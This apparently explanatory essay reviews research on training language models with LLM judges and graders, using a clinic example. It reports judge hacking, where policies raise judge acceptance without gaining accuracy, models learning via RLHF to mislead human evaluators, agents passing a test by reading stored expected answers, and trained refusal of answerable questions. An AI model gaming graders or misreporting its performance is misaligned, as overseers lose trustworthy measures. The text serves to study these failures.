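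Among the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but the strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. Yue and Vance then tested the trained model on 187 other former-state capitals that Llama had got right before training. It said "I don't know" to 98% of these questions, including the one about the Roman Empire, for which all 32 of its earlier samples had said Rome. It refused only 1% of the questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

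The judge scored some of these answers just below the strict threshold, without rating them as wrong. For example, it gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 of being the capital of the Roman Republic, when the threshold was 0.98. Slightly lower scores on questions about the capitals of former states were enough for Llama to learn to refuse such questions in general. It refused even most of those whose answers the judge would have accepted.

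To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the twelve training answers. Llama refused 31% of the unseen former-state capitals when the grader rejected none of the twelve, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all of them. With a more lenient grader, which accepted about as many answers as the answer key, changing the twelve verdicts raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. Each setting had only two or three runs, but Llama refused more of the capitals in every run with all twelve rejected than in any run with none rejected.

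Models trained by strict judges refused to answer 25.5% of the new questions they had got right before training. At the same abstention rate, models trained with random rejections refused 26.6%. The strict judges concentrated the lost answers in certain categories without increasing their overall number.

At the lenient threshold, the loss would be even easier to miss. Llama scored 81.0, compared with 81.7 at the default threshold, and gave a third as many wrong answers. Many developers would choose this version, although it refused 42% of the questions about former-state capitals.

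Letting five judges vote didn't help. At the same strictness, the majority's verdicts led Qwen to refuse to name 85% of the former-state capitals it could name before training, and Llama 95%. The panel was better overall than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the judges tended to reject the same right answers, and a majority vote can't correct an error that most of them make.

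Errors in an answer key can cause similar damage. The NQ-open key matched text against short reference answers, so it rejected 37–39% of the answers that Sonnet's check counted as right. These errors were spread over all kinds of questions, and the models learned to refuse in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs said "I don't know" to everything.

### Evaluating by kind of case

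The clinic could miss such a loss in the same way. Suppose 30 of its 1,000 patients are pregnant. Before training, the model refers 6 of these 30 and 294 of the others. After training, it refers all 30 and 270 of the others. The overall referral rate is 30% both times, but no pregnant patient can now get treatment on the spot. To see this, the clinic has to count referrals separately for each kind of patient.

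Yue and Vance recommend a check before training and another afterwards. Before training, a developer runs the judge on answers that the untrained model gives consistently, and counts how many it rejects for each kind of question. This needs no labels. If the judge rejects most of the answers to one kind of question, the trained model will probably stop answering that kind. After training, the developer counts the model's refusals for each kind.

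The count before training correctly predicted the loss of a second category, questions of the form "In what country is X?". The strict judges had rejected 62% of Llama's confident right answers to such training questions. On new questions of this form that Llama had answered confidently and correctly, the models trained with those judges refused 83%, compared with 42% after equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. At the lenient threshold, however, the count hardly predicted which kinds of question would be most affected (a rank correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.65 at the strict threshold), so it can't replace the check after training.

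Choosing the categories is harder than counting. Capital questions had the lowest overall rejection rate of the ten kinds in the main comparison because most were about familiar countries. That overall rate hid the loss of former states. Each category also needs enough cases. If a clinic tests only five pregnant patients and the model refers none, the true referral rate could still be as high as 45%. Yue and Vance had only five test examples of the country question at first, so they ran the trained models on 2,569 more questions.

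### Using the vote as the reward

Since the graders' knowledge contributed so little, Yue and Vance also trained models on the models' own votes. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer counted as correct, and otherwise only "I don't know" earned a reward. The votes stayed fixed during training, like the confidence rankings in RLSF.

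The resulting models scored on average 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key, with an interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. This average slightly overstates how well the method works because it includes NQ-open, where the answer key was poor. On the other two datasets, the own-vote models scored 1.2 points lower on average. They refused to answer only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the questions about former-state capitals.

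Most of that deficit came from Qwen on TriviaQA, where over-confidence put it 3.4 points behind. Its answers were right half the time only when 29 of 32 samples agreed, so a threshold of 20 rewarded many errors. Raising the threshold to 27 solved the problem, but finding the right value requires labelled questions, and 100 labels gave only a rough estimate. Better graders still helped somewhat. Models trained with Sonnet scored 2.0 points more than the own-vote models, and those trained with the reference-guided judge scored 3.1 more.

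### Can training find answers the untrained model never gives?

A model has little to discover from training on factual questions, because reasoning rarely supplies a fact that it lacks. In mathematics, it could learn a method that also works on new problems. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that current training doesn't achieve this.

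Researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with rewards from answer checks instead of judges. The trained models led at pass@1, but the untrained ones overtook them as the number of samples per problem grew. On the Minerva math benchmark, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at pass@128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On the 2024 AIME competition, the untrained model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

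Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose an untrained model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@256 is practically 100%. If training raises the chance to 90% on 70 problems and lowers it to zero on the other 30, pass@1 rises to 63% and pass@256 falls to 70%.

Huang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect limits of this kind. They define a coverage coefficient,

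C_cov = E[1 / π_base(y* | x)],

where π_base is the untrained model, y* is its most probable response to prompt x, and the average is over prompts. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses from the untrained model and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to C_cov to sharpen it. If y* has a probability of 0.5 for every prompt, the coefficient is 2. If the probability is one in 10,000 for just one prompt in a hundred, the coefficient rises to about 102, so a few rare responses can dominate the cost.

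The bound doesn't apply to training that deliberately explores unlikely responses. Huang and colleagues show that such training can need fewer samples under additional assumptions. The bound also concerns the model's most probable response, which may be wrong. The theorem therefore explains why rare responses take many samples to learn, but it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning can never teach a new solution.

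*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a similar limit in experiments. Models learned a new action only after it had succeeded in enough groups of attempts, and the team could calculate the required number before training. A solution with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt appears in only about 8% of groups of eight, so the policy has few opportunities to learn it.

#### Lucky guesses

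Pass@k at large k also rewards guessing, as *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns for tasks with few possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed ahead of its untrained version on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 samples. The trained model showed little advantage on MATH-500 and AMC23, and none on Minerva.

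This is some evidence of better reasoning, but an 8-billion-parameter language model checked most of the solutions, and it may have favoured the trained model's style. The researchers ran each check several times and read some of the hardest cases themselves. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions by hand, and found at least one with correct reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that their untrained model solved. Their untrained models also caught up with the trained ones on programming problems, and guessing can't easily explain that because a program has to pass every test.

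#### Longer training and different starting points

Another objection is that most experiments stop too early. The developers of ProRL, which trains for much longer than usual, reported that their model could solve new problems. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, included its second version in a comparison of 20 released models with the models from which their training had started. Yang divided each gain in pass@1 into three parts:

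- finishing, which means answering before the token limit
- reliability, which means being right once finished
- reach, which means solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse

Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and math problems. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only 3.5% of these successes held up on resampling or reading. For the second version of ProRL, the whole gain on physics at its training limit came from finishing answers. But all the starting models had already learned to reason at length, so the study is weaker evidence about training that begins from a plain base model.

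The starting point seems to matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to an early checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the team first fine-tuned the checkpoint on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 across several model families, but a teacher supplied guidance on the hardest problems. Yue and colleagues had found earlier that learning from a stronger model's solutions can extend what a model solves.

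*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives the clearest evidence against a fixed limit. Some problems the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. Chance could explain part of this, because a problem with a 1-in-500 chance of being solved per attempt has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts and a 40% chance of being solved in the next 256. But training only on the hardest problems also raised overall pass@256 above the untrained model's, which is harder to explain by chance. The paper attributes the usual decline to continued practice on problems the model can already solve.

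Training can therefore produce new solutions, but they seem to account for little of the gain in most released models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples, although a single sample succeeded only 23.5% of the time.

Agnihotri and Kapoor found that pass@4 rose with their calibrated judge, but four attempts are too few to tell whether the model gained a new ability or became more reliable at an old one. If the untrained model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@4 is only 34%, but its pass@64 is 99.9%.

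For a clinic, the own-vote baseline is usually more relevant than pass@k. A model that suggests the right treatment once in 256 attempts counts as successful at pass@256, but the clinic can't tell which suggestion to follow.

### One answer instead of 32

Training can still be worthwhile if the model only matches the vote it could produce before training. For 1,000 patients, the vote needs 32 responses each, or 32,000 in total, while the trained model needs 1,000 and returns each answer sooner. A training run in Yue and Vance's study generated 30,720 answers and took about three hours on a single graphics processor. The vote would need about that many extra responses for 1,000 patients, so a busy service would soon save more computation than training used. Each avoided response would save more if the model wrote out long reasoning instead of answering in a few words.

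This saving is possible without reinforcement learning. Yue and Vance also fitted a simple classifier to the untrained model's internal activations, using 750 labelled questions, to predict when the model would answer correctly. Abstaining when the classifier predicted a wrong answer scored within 0.4 points of training with the answer key on PopQA and TriviaQA, and four to six points higher on NQ-open. This method also needs only one answer per question.

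The vote does show the clinic how many samples agree, which a bare answer leaves out. If 23 of 32 agree, the clinic can decide whether to treat or refer based on how serious a wrong treatment would currently be, and it can change its threshold when that changes. A model trained to say "I don't know" has one trade-off between wrong answers and abstentions built in, and the clinic may have to retrain it to get a different one.

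## Checks that the judge and the labels cannot influence

Developers can use control rewards and votes among samples to tell real improvement from sharpening only if they grade the answers with something other than the judge. A hidden check does this with a test of correctness that the judge never sees and that is never used in training. The clinic's developer could set aside 300 patients whose diagnoses a laboratory has confirmed, and keep those results from both the policy and the judge.

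Keeping a check hidden from the AI being tested takes care. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes AI agents that passed all 47 cases in a test of contract analysis because their workspace contained saved copies of the expected answers. Without access to those files, they passed 68.1%. A badly written case exposed the problem, because the agents had passed it even though it required them to flag an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would do. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases in tests, so that a perfect score prompts an investigation.

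A hidden check also becomes less reliable the more developers use it to choose between models. If a developer tries 20 versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best on the 300 patients, that score will be partly due to luck, and the developer needs new patients to measure the model fairly.

### The judge–truth gap

The judge–truth gap is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are right. Let a be the policy's accuracy. The judge's false-positive rate, f, is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate, m, is the share of right answers it rejects. Then

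acceptance = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f,

and subtracting a gives

gap = (1 − a)f − a·m.

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong, because a judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers.

In Zhou's main experiment, the policy was right 20.9% of the time before training. The judge accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers and 96.4% of its right ones. The overall acceptance rate was therefore 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716, which exceeded accuracy by 0.507. The gap would have been 0.791 if the judge had accepted every answer.

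The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy can be zero even when the judge is inaccurate, because its two kinds of error can cancel out. If a policy is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, each kind of error affects 8% of all answers and the gap is zero. A developer should therefore report both error rates along with the gap, and track how they change during training.

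### Acceptance that rises while accuracy stays flat

Zhou used the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as policy and judge. In each of two rounds, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school math questions from GSM8K. The judge scored them without a reference answer, and direct preference optimization trained the policy to prefer the accepted answers to the rejected ones. The hidden check compared the policy's final answers with the known answers to 1,319 other questions.

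Averaged over three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The gap between the two grew to 73.5 percentage points. About two-thirds of that gap existed before training, because the judge was lenient from the start, and training added the rest. Over five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy still didn't change significantly.

A control run shows that the judge's reward caused the increase. When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the known answers and kept everything else the same, the gap changed by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 3 points.

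The headline gap of 0.735 is weak evidence about policies that are usually right, because Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low. The same model solves 93% of these problems when it can work them out, but Zhou had it answer without reasoning, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. When the policy was allowed to reason, it was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap after training was only 0.086, though that figure comes from a single run. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, accuracy was 89% and the gap was slightly negative.

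Even so, the gap can be small when the judge is poor. After training in the version with reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. The gap was small because there were few wrong answers to accept, but those errors still matter to the patients who receive them.

The problem also appears without the artificial format. Before any training, a small Qwen3 model reasoned freely about programming problems, and 30% of its programs passed hidden tests. The share of its own programs that it accepted was 27.5 points higher. In another experiment, Zhou trained a Gemma policy on its own judgments five times with different random seeds. Acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and didn't rise in the other two.

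Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern with GRPO and policies that wrote out their solutions. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies against judges from several families, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 200 questions outside the training set. Acceptance by the judges rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. Single runs gained up to 8.5 points, so the results don't rule out small improvements. Rewarding correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points from the same reward, and the interval for that gain includes zero, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judges alone.

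Better judges limited the damage. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge's acceptance rate reached 100%. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, accuracy stayed at 33% and the acceptance rate rose from 47% to 58%. Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment used an even larger judge, whose average score stayed below the true share of correct answers.

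Wang's results also show that sharpening can look like improvement on a hidden check. After 50 steps with one judge, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 23 points when its answers were sampled, but by only 3.5 points when it always took the most likely next token, and chance could explain the smaller gain. A developer should therefore apply the hidden check to the answers that users would receive, and compare them with the untrained model's vote.

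### Degrees of independence

A check is useful to the extent that its errors occur on different answers than the judge's errors do. The table lists common checks from least to most independent.

| Check | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Another judge | A different model's opinion | The same plausible error may convince both models |
| A panel of judges | Several models' opinions | The members may share blind spots |
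| A judge that solves the problem first | An answer reached without relying on the policy's answer | The judge may be unable to solve the problem, or may make the same mistake |
| Blinded experts | The opinions of people who don't know which model wrote the answer | Persuasive writing may mislead them |
| Execution or measurement | What a program does, or a physical result | The test may measure the wrong thing |

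Zhou applied several of these checks to the trained policy's answers. The last column below is calculated from the two error rates and the policy's accuracy of about 20%.

| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 90.6% | 96.5% | 21% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 56.8% | 65.0% | 22% |
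| Gemma, 12 billion parameters | 91.8% | 96.9% | 21% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 76.6% | 93.1% | 24% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 55.2% | 63.8% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B, solving the problem without seeing the answer | 1.0% | 97% | 96% |

In the panel's best run, an answer chosen at random had a 20% chance of being right, and an answer approved by all three members had only a 23% chance. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers.

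### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

If two judges make exactly the same mistakes, the second adds no information. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges a panel of n is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.206 among ten judges built from five open models. The panel was therefore worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring it above 1/0.206, or about 4.9.

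Other panels do worse. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Difficult items explained only a small part of the shortfall. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks labels for online shopping data, a panel of 21 judges was equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and still at 0.34 between judges from different families.

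These numbers measure how much information the votes contain, not how often the majority is right. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members, whereas Kohli's panel roughly matched its best member on one dataset and did worse on two others. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was 91–93% accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so their votes contained only as much information as those of 1.4 independent judges. Their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges but was right only 91.5% of the time.

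Ignoring errors that judges share can also make a difference between two models look more certain than it is. If ten judges compare 100 pairs of answers, a developer might treat their votes as 1,000 separate observations. In one category of a standard benchmark, Hossain and colleagues found that counting every vote separately produced a significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted once. In mathematics, the two methods almost always gave the same result.

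All these correlations come from ordinary answers. Training against a judge makes the problem worse because it favours errors that the judge accepts, and other models often accept them too. After training in Zhou's experiment, all three families accepted wrong answers to 255 questions on which they hadn't all accepted the policy's earlier answer. On 117 of those questions, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer.

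Using the panel as the reward didn't help. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges, and the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge not used in training also accepted more wrong answers, rising from 56% to 85%. A second judge's approval is therefore weak evidence of improvement, even when that judge comes from another company and had no role in training. Its disapproval is more informative because it can reveal a problem the first judge missed.

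### A judge that solves the problem first

The sharp drop in the last row of Zhou's results suggests that the judge had the knowledge to reject most of the wrong answers but relied too much on the answer it was shown. To test this, Zhou kept the answer visible and changed only the procedure. The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and reject when unsure, but it accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. This test used 128 questions, and the judge's own answer was right 97% of the time.

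This works because a judge that reaches its answer independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% in this experiment. An ordinary judge has no such limit. The judge that had only been told to recompute accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, which shows that its supposed recomputation depended on the policy's answer.

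When the method was used as a training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, but the policy's accuracy didn't improve. Because the judge compares the policy's answer with its own, it will reward a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake as the policy. The method also needs a short final answer to compare, which a treatment plan or an essay doesn't provide.

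Solving the problem first helps only if the judge is good enough to solve it. When Zhou had judges choose among 16 candidate programs, solving first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 0.378 to 0.227. The gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Extra computation may also explain part of the benefit. In the experiment with a Gemma policy, the judge that solved first could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write only 256.

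Wahi found a smaller benefit from a related change. A judge that rated code directories from 1 to 5 matched the reference rating exactly on 23 of 54 when it gave the score first, and on 28 when it had to write its reasons first. Four earlier rewordings of its instructions had produced no gain.

### Persuasive answers can mislead people too

Human experts don't share a language model's training, but convincing answers can mislead them too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who evaluate them. Zhou treats the deception of reference-free judges as the counterpart of that result. People's errors are also correlated. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models.

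Experts therefore need some of the same protection from bias as a judge. At the clinic, a doctor could read the patient's notes and write down a decision before seeing the model's advice. The developer should also hide from the doctor which model gave the advice, whether it came before or after training, how the judge scored it, and what the record contains. Otherwise, a doctor who expects the new model to be better may read its answers more generously.

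Expert review is expensive, and experts don't always reach a clear verdict. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes paid mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to grade proofs written by AI. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to fix, but some proofs were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain.

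Running a program or taking a measurement avoids the problem of persuasion, because a confident explanation doesn't change whether the program passes its tests or what a blood sample contains. These are the strongest checks where they exist, but only if they measure what the developer cares about. A program can pass every test and still fail in a situation the tests leave out.

### Judges that score well overall but choose badly

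Developers often check a judge by measuring how closely its scores follow reference scores over a large set of answers. This can be misleading if the judge has to choose between answers to the same question. Suppose two answers to an easy question deserve 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard question deserve 0.3 and 0.2. A judge that gives both easy answers 0.85 and both hard answers 0.30 has a correlation of 0.99 with the true scores, yet it can't tell which answer to either question is better.

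Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scored answer achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would bring. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

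Ties were one cause. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of comparisons. With only two candidates, asking it to compare the answers directly raised its share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter test with four candidates, direct comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately. Results also varied between judges, from 19% of the possible improvement for a Llama model to 69% for GPT-5.2.

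Including obviously bad answers in the test makes any judge look better. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four. A developer should test a judge on answers that are as similar to each other as the ones it will compare in training. Landesberg didn't train any models, but a judge that is bad at choosing among similar answers would also give GRPO a poor signal.

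Choosing among more candidates can widen the gap between a judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate. When a small Qwen judge in Zhou's programming experiment picked from 16 candidates instead of taking the first, the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

A judge can also appear more accurate than it is because its developer tuned it on the cases used to test it. Wahi adjusted the code-rating judge's instructions until its ratings exactly matched human ratings on 80% of 15 directories. On the full set of 54, the ratings matched on 51.9%. If the 15 were among the 54, as seems likely, the ratings matched on about 41% of the other 39.

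Senior engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 directories. A model tuned to match their ratings labeled the other 39, so the fall in agreement may partly reflect that model's errors rather than disagreement with people. The 15 directories the engineers rated are too few for a precise estimate. Even if nobody had tuned the judge on them, 12 agreements out of 15 would be consistent with a true agreement rate of anywhere from about 55% to 93%.

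### Errors in the reference labels

A hidden check is only as reliable as its labels. Wahi describes an optimizer that rewrote an AI agent's instructions using labels from faulty software, which had systematically recorded some contract violations as compliant. The agent correctly reported that one contract lacked required tax clauses, but this counted as a mistake under the faulty label. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at checking contracts.

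Widely used benchmarks contain many such errors. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects, and a model passes a task if its code passes a set of tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of these 138 tasks seriously flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that weren't in the task description, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

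The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 often failed, so it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the 80.9% that the best models had reached. Most of those models' remaining failures would then reflect flaws in the test. Auditing only the failures also can't reveal tests that accept bad code, because code that passes such a test is counted as a success.

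GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which suggests that it already knew something about them. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Flawed tests increase the advantage of memorization, because a model that remembers the original solution can meet requirements that the task description leaves out.

Expert review had not prevented these errors. Three engineers had checked each of 1,699 original tasks to select the 500. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken.

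FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written and checked by mathematicians, had a similar history. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In the hardest tier, which originally had 50 problems, it corrected 12 and removed 7.

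Label errors can also make judges' errors look more correlated than they are. Suppose three judges make independent errors on 5% of cases, and 3% of the labels are wrong. Whenever a label is wrong, the judges that answer correctly all appear to make the same mistake. Each judge would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their errors would appear to correlate at 0.33 instead of zero. Part of the 0.56 correlation among leading models may therefore come from faulty labels. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels at random barely changed their estimate for the ten open judges, but those judges made many more errors of their own, so label errors mattered less.

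### Reviewing disagreements blind

Reviewing every label is often too expensive, so a developer may review only the cases where the model disagrees with the record. Reviewers should see the two answers in random order, without knowing which came from the record. Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI says its reviewers worked blind in this way. OpenAI's engineers worked independently of one another, which reduces any one reviewer's influence but doesn't remove an expectation they all share.

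Suppose the clinic's trained model agrees with the record on 850 of 1,000 patients. Doctors review the other 150 and side with the model in 60 cases, with the record in 70, and with neither in 20. Correcting only these labels raises the model's measured accuracy from 85% to 91%. But the model and the record may both be wrong when they agree, so the doctors should check a random sample of the agreements. If both are wrong in 5 of 100 sampled cases, about 42 of the 850 agreements are errors, and the model's estimated accuracy falls to 87%.

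The doctors also need to review the untrained model's disagreements with the record. If they review only the trained model's disagreements, its score rises by 60 answers that the record had marked wrong, while similar answers from the untrained model still count as wrong. The developer could then report an improvement that came entirely from the review. For a fair comparison, the doctors review both models' disagreements together, without knowing which model gave each answer. If they remain divided on a case after discussing it, the developer can report that case separately instead of assigning it a label.

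## Whether stated confidence helps someone act or defer

Corrected labels give the clinic a better estimate of how often the model is right overall. The clinic also needs to know how likely the model is to be right about a particular patient, so it can decide whether to follow the advice or refer the patient. Reinforcement learning can raise a model's accuracy while leaving its stated confidence almost useless for that decision.

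### Why right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of naming the right treatment for a patient. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess earns 0.3 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. A lucky guess also earns as much as an answer the model worked out from the notes, and stating 99% confidence in the guess does not reduce the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that such rewards encourage over-confident guessing.

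Preference-based rewards can have the same effect. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng and colleagues traced overconfidence to reward models and included stated confidence scores in the reward model's training to counter it.

One remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Tan and colleagues, who compared calibration rewards in July 2026, describe an earlier scheme in which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering then has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9, the same exchange rate as in the clinic's net benefit. An answer with a 30% chance of being right then scores −6 on average. But the scheme builds a single threshold into the model, whereas a reliable stated probability lets each clinic apply its own.

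### More accurate, but still certain of everything

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on decisions with fixed options. The team, mostly from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, trained three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 common-sense questions and 500 prompts to classify as safe or unsafe. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to give the recorded answer immediately. Under GRPO, the models reasoned first and received a reward of 1 for matching the label. The team measured confidence as the probability of the token that states the decision.

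The table gives accuracy and ECE for the smallest model, both in percentage points. OpenBookQA and XSTest were not used in training.

| Test | Untrained | Fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 67.5 / 29.9 | 68.6 / 7.4 | 73.7 / 24.4 | 73.7 / 16.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 78.8 / 19.0 | 79.2 / 4.6 | 86.2 / 11.5 | 88.3 / 5.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation (safety) | 82.2 / 16.2 | 83.7 / 3.5 | 87.8 / 12.2 | 88.6 / 8.7 |
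| XSTest (safety) | 74.9 / 23.0 | 76.0 / 11.9 | 79.8 / 20.2 | 80.0 / 15.5 |

Across all models and tests, GRPO was on average about three points more accurate than fine-tuning, but fine-tuning gave much better calibration. GRPO lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) mainly because the models made fewer mistakes. On both safety tests, the small model's ECE after GRPO equals its error rate, as happens when a model gives every answer a probability near 1. A clinic that acted on answers with confidence of at least 0.9 would have acted on practically all of them, whether or not they were correct.

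GRPO could have taught the models to express doubt only if some of their responses already did so. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each training question from the untrained models, and in 95% to nearly 100% of them the decision had a probability above 0.99. When the team replaced the reasoning with text from another question that supported a different decision, the models switched to that decision in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The decision token's probability therefore reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, even if the reasoning is wrong.

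This suggests that the models may instead have been well calibrated after fine-tuning because they didn't reason before answering. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. It also doesn't measure how well the probabilities rank answers, and the ranking can be useful even when the probabilities are crowded near 1. In one of Damani and colleagues' tests, the probability of the answer's tokens had an ECE of 0.36, yet it separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other measure they tried, with an AUC of 0.72.

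The proposed correction trains the decision token separately, with a target probability of 1 after a right answer and an even spread over the options after a wrong one. Compared with plain GRPO, the correction lowered the ECE by 3 to 8 points in all twelve combinations of model and test, and accuracy changed by less than 3 points.

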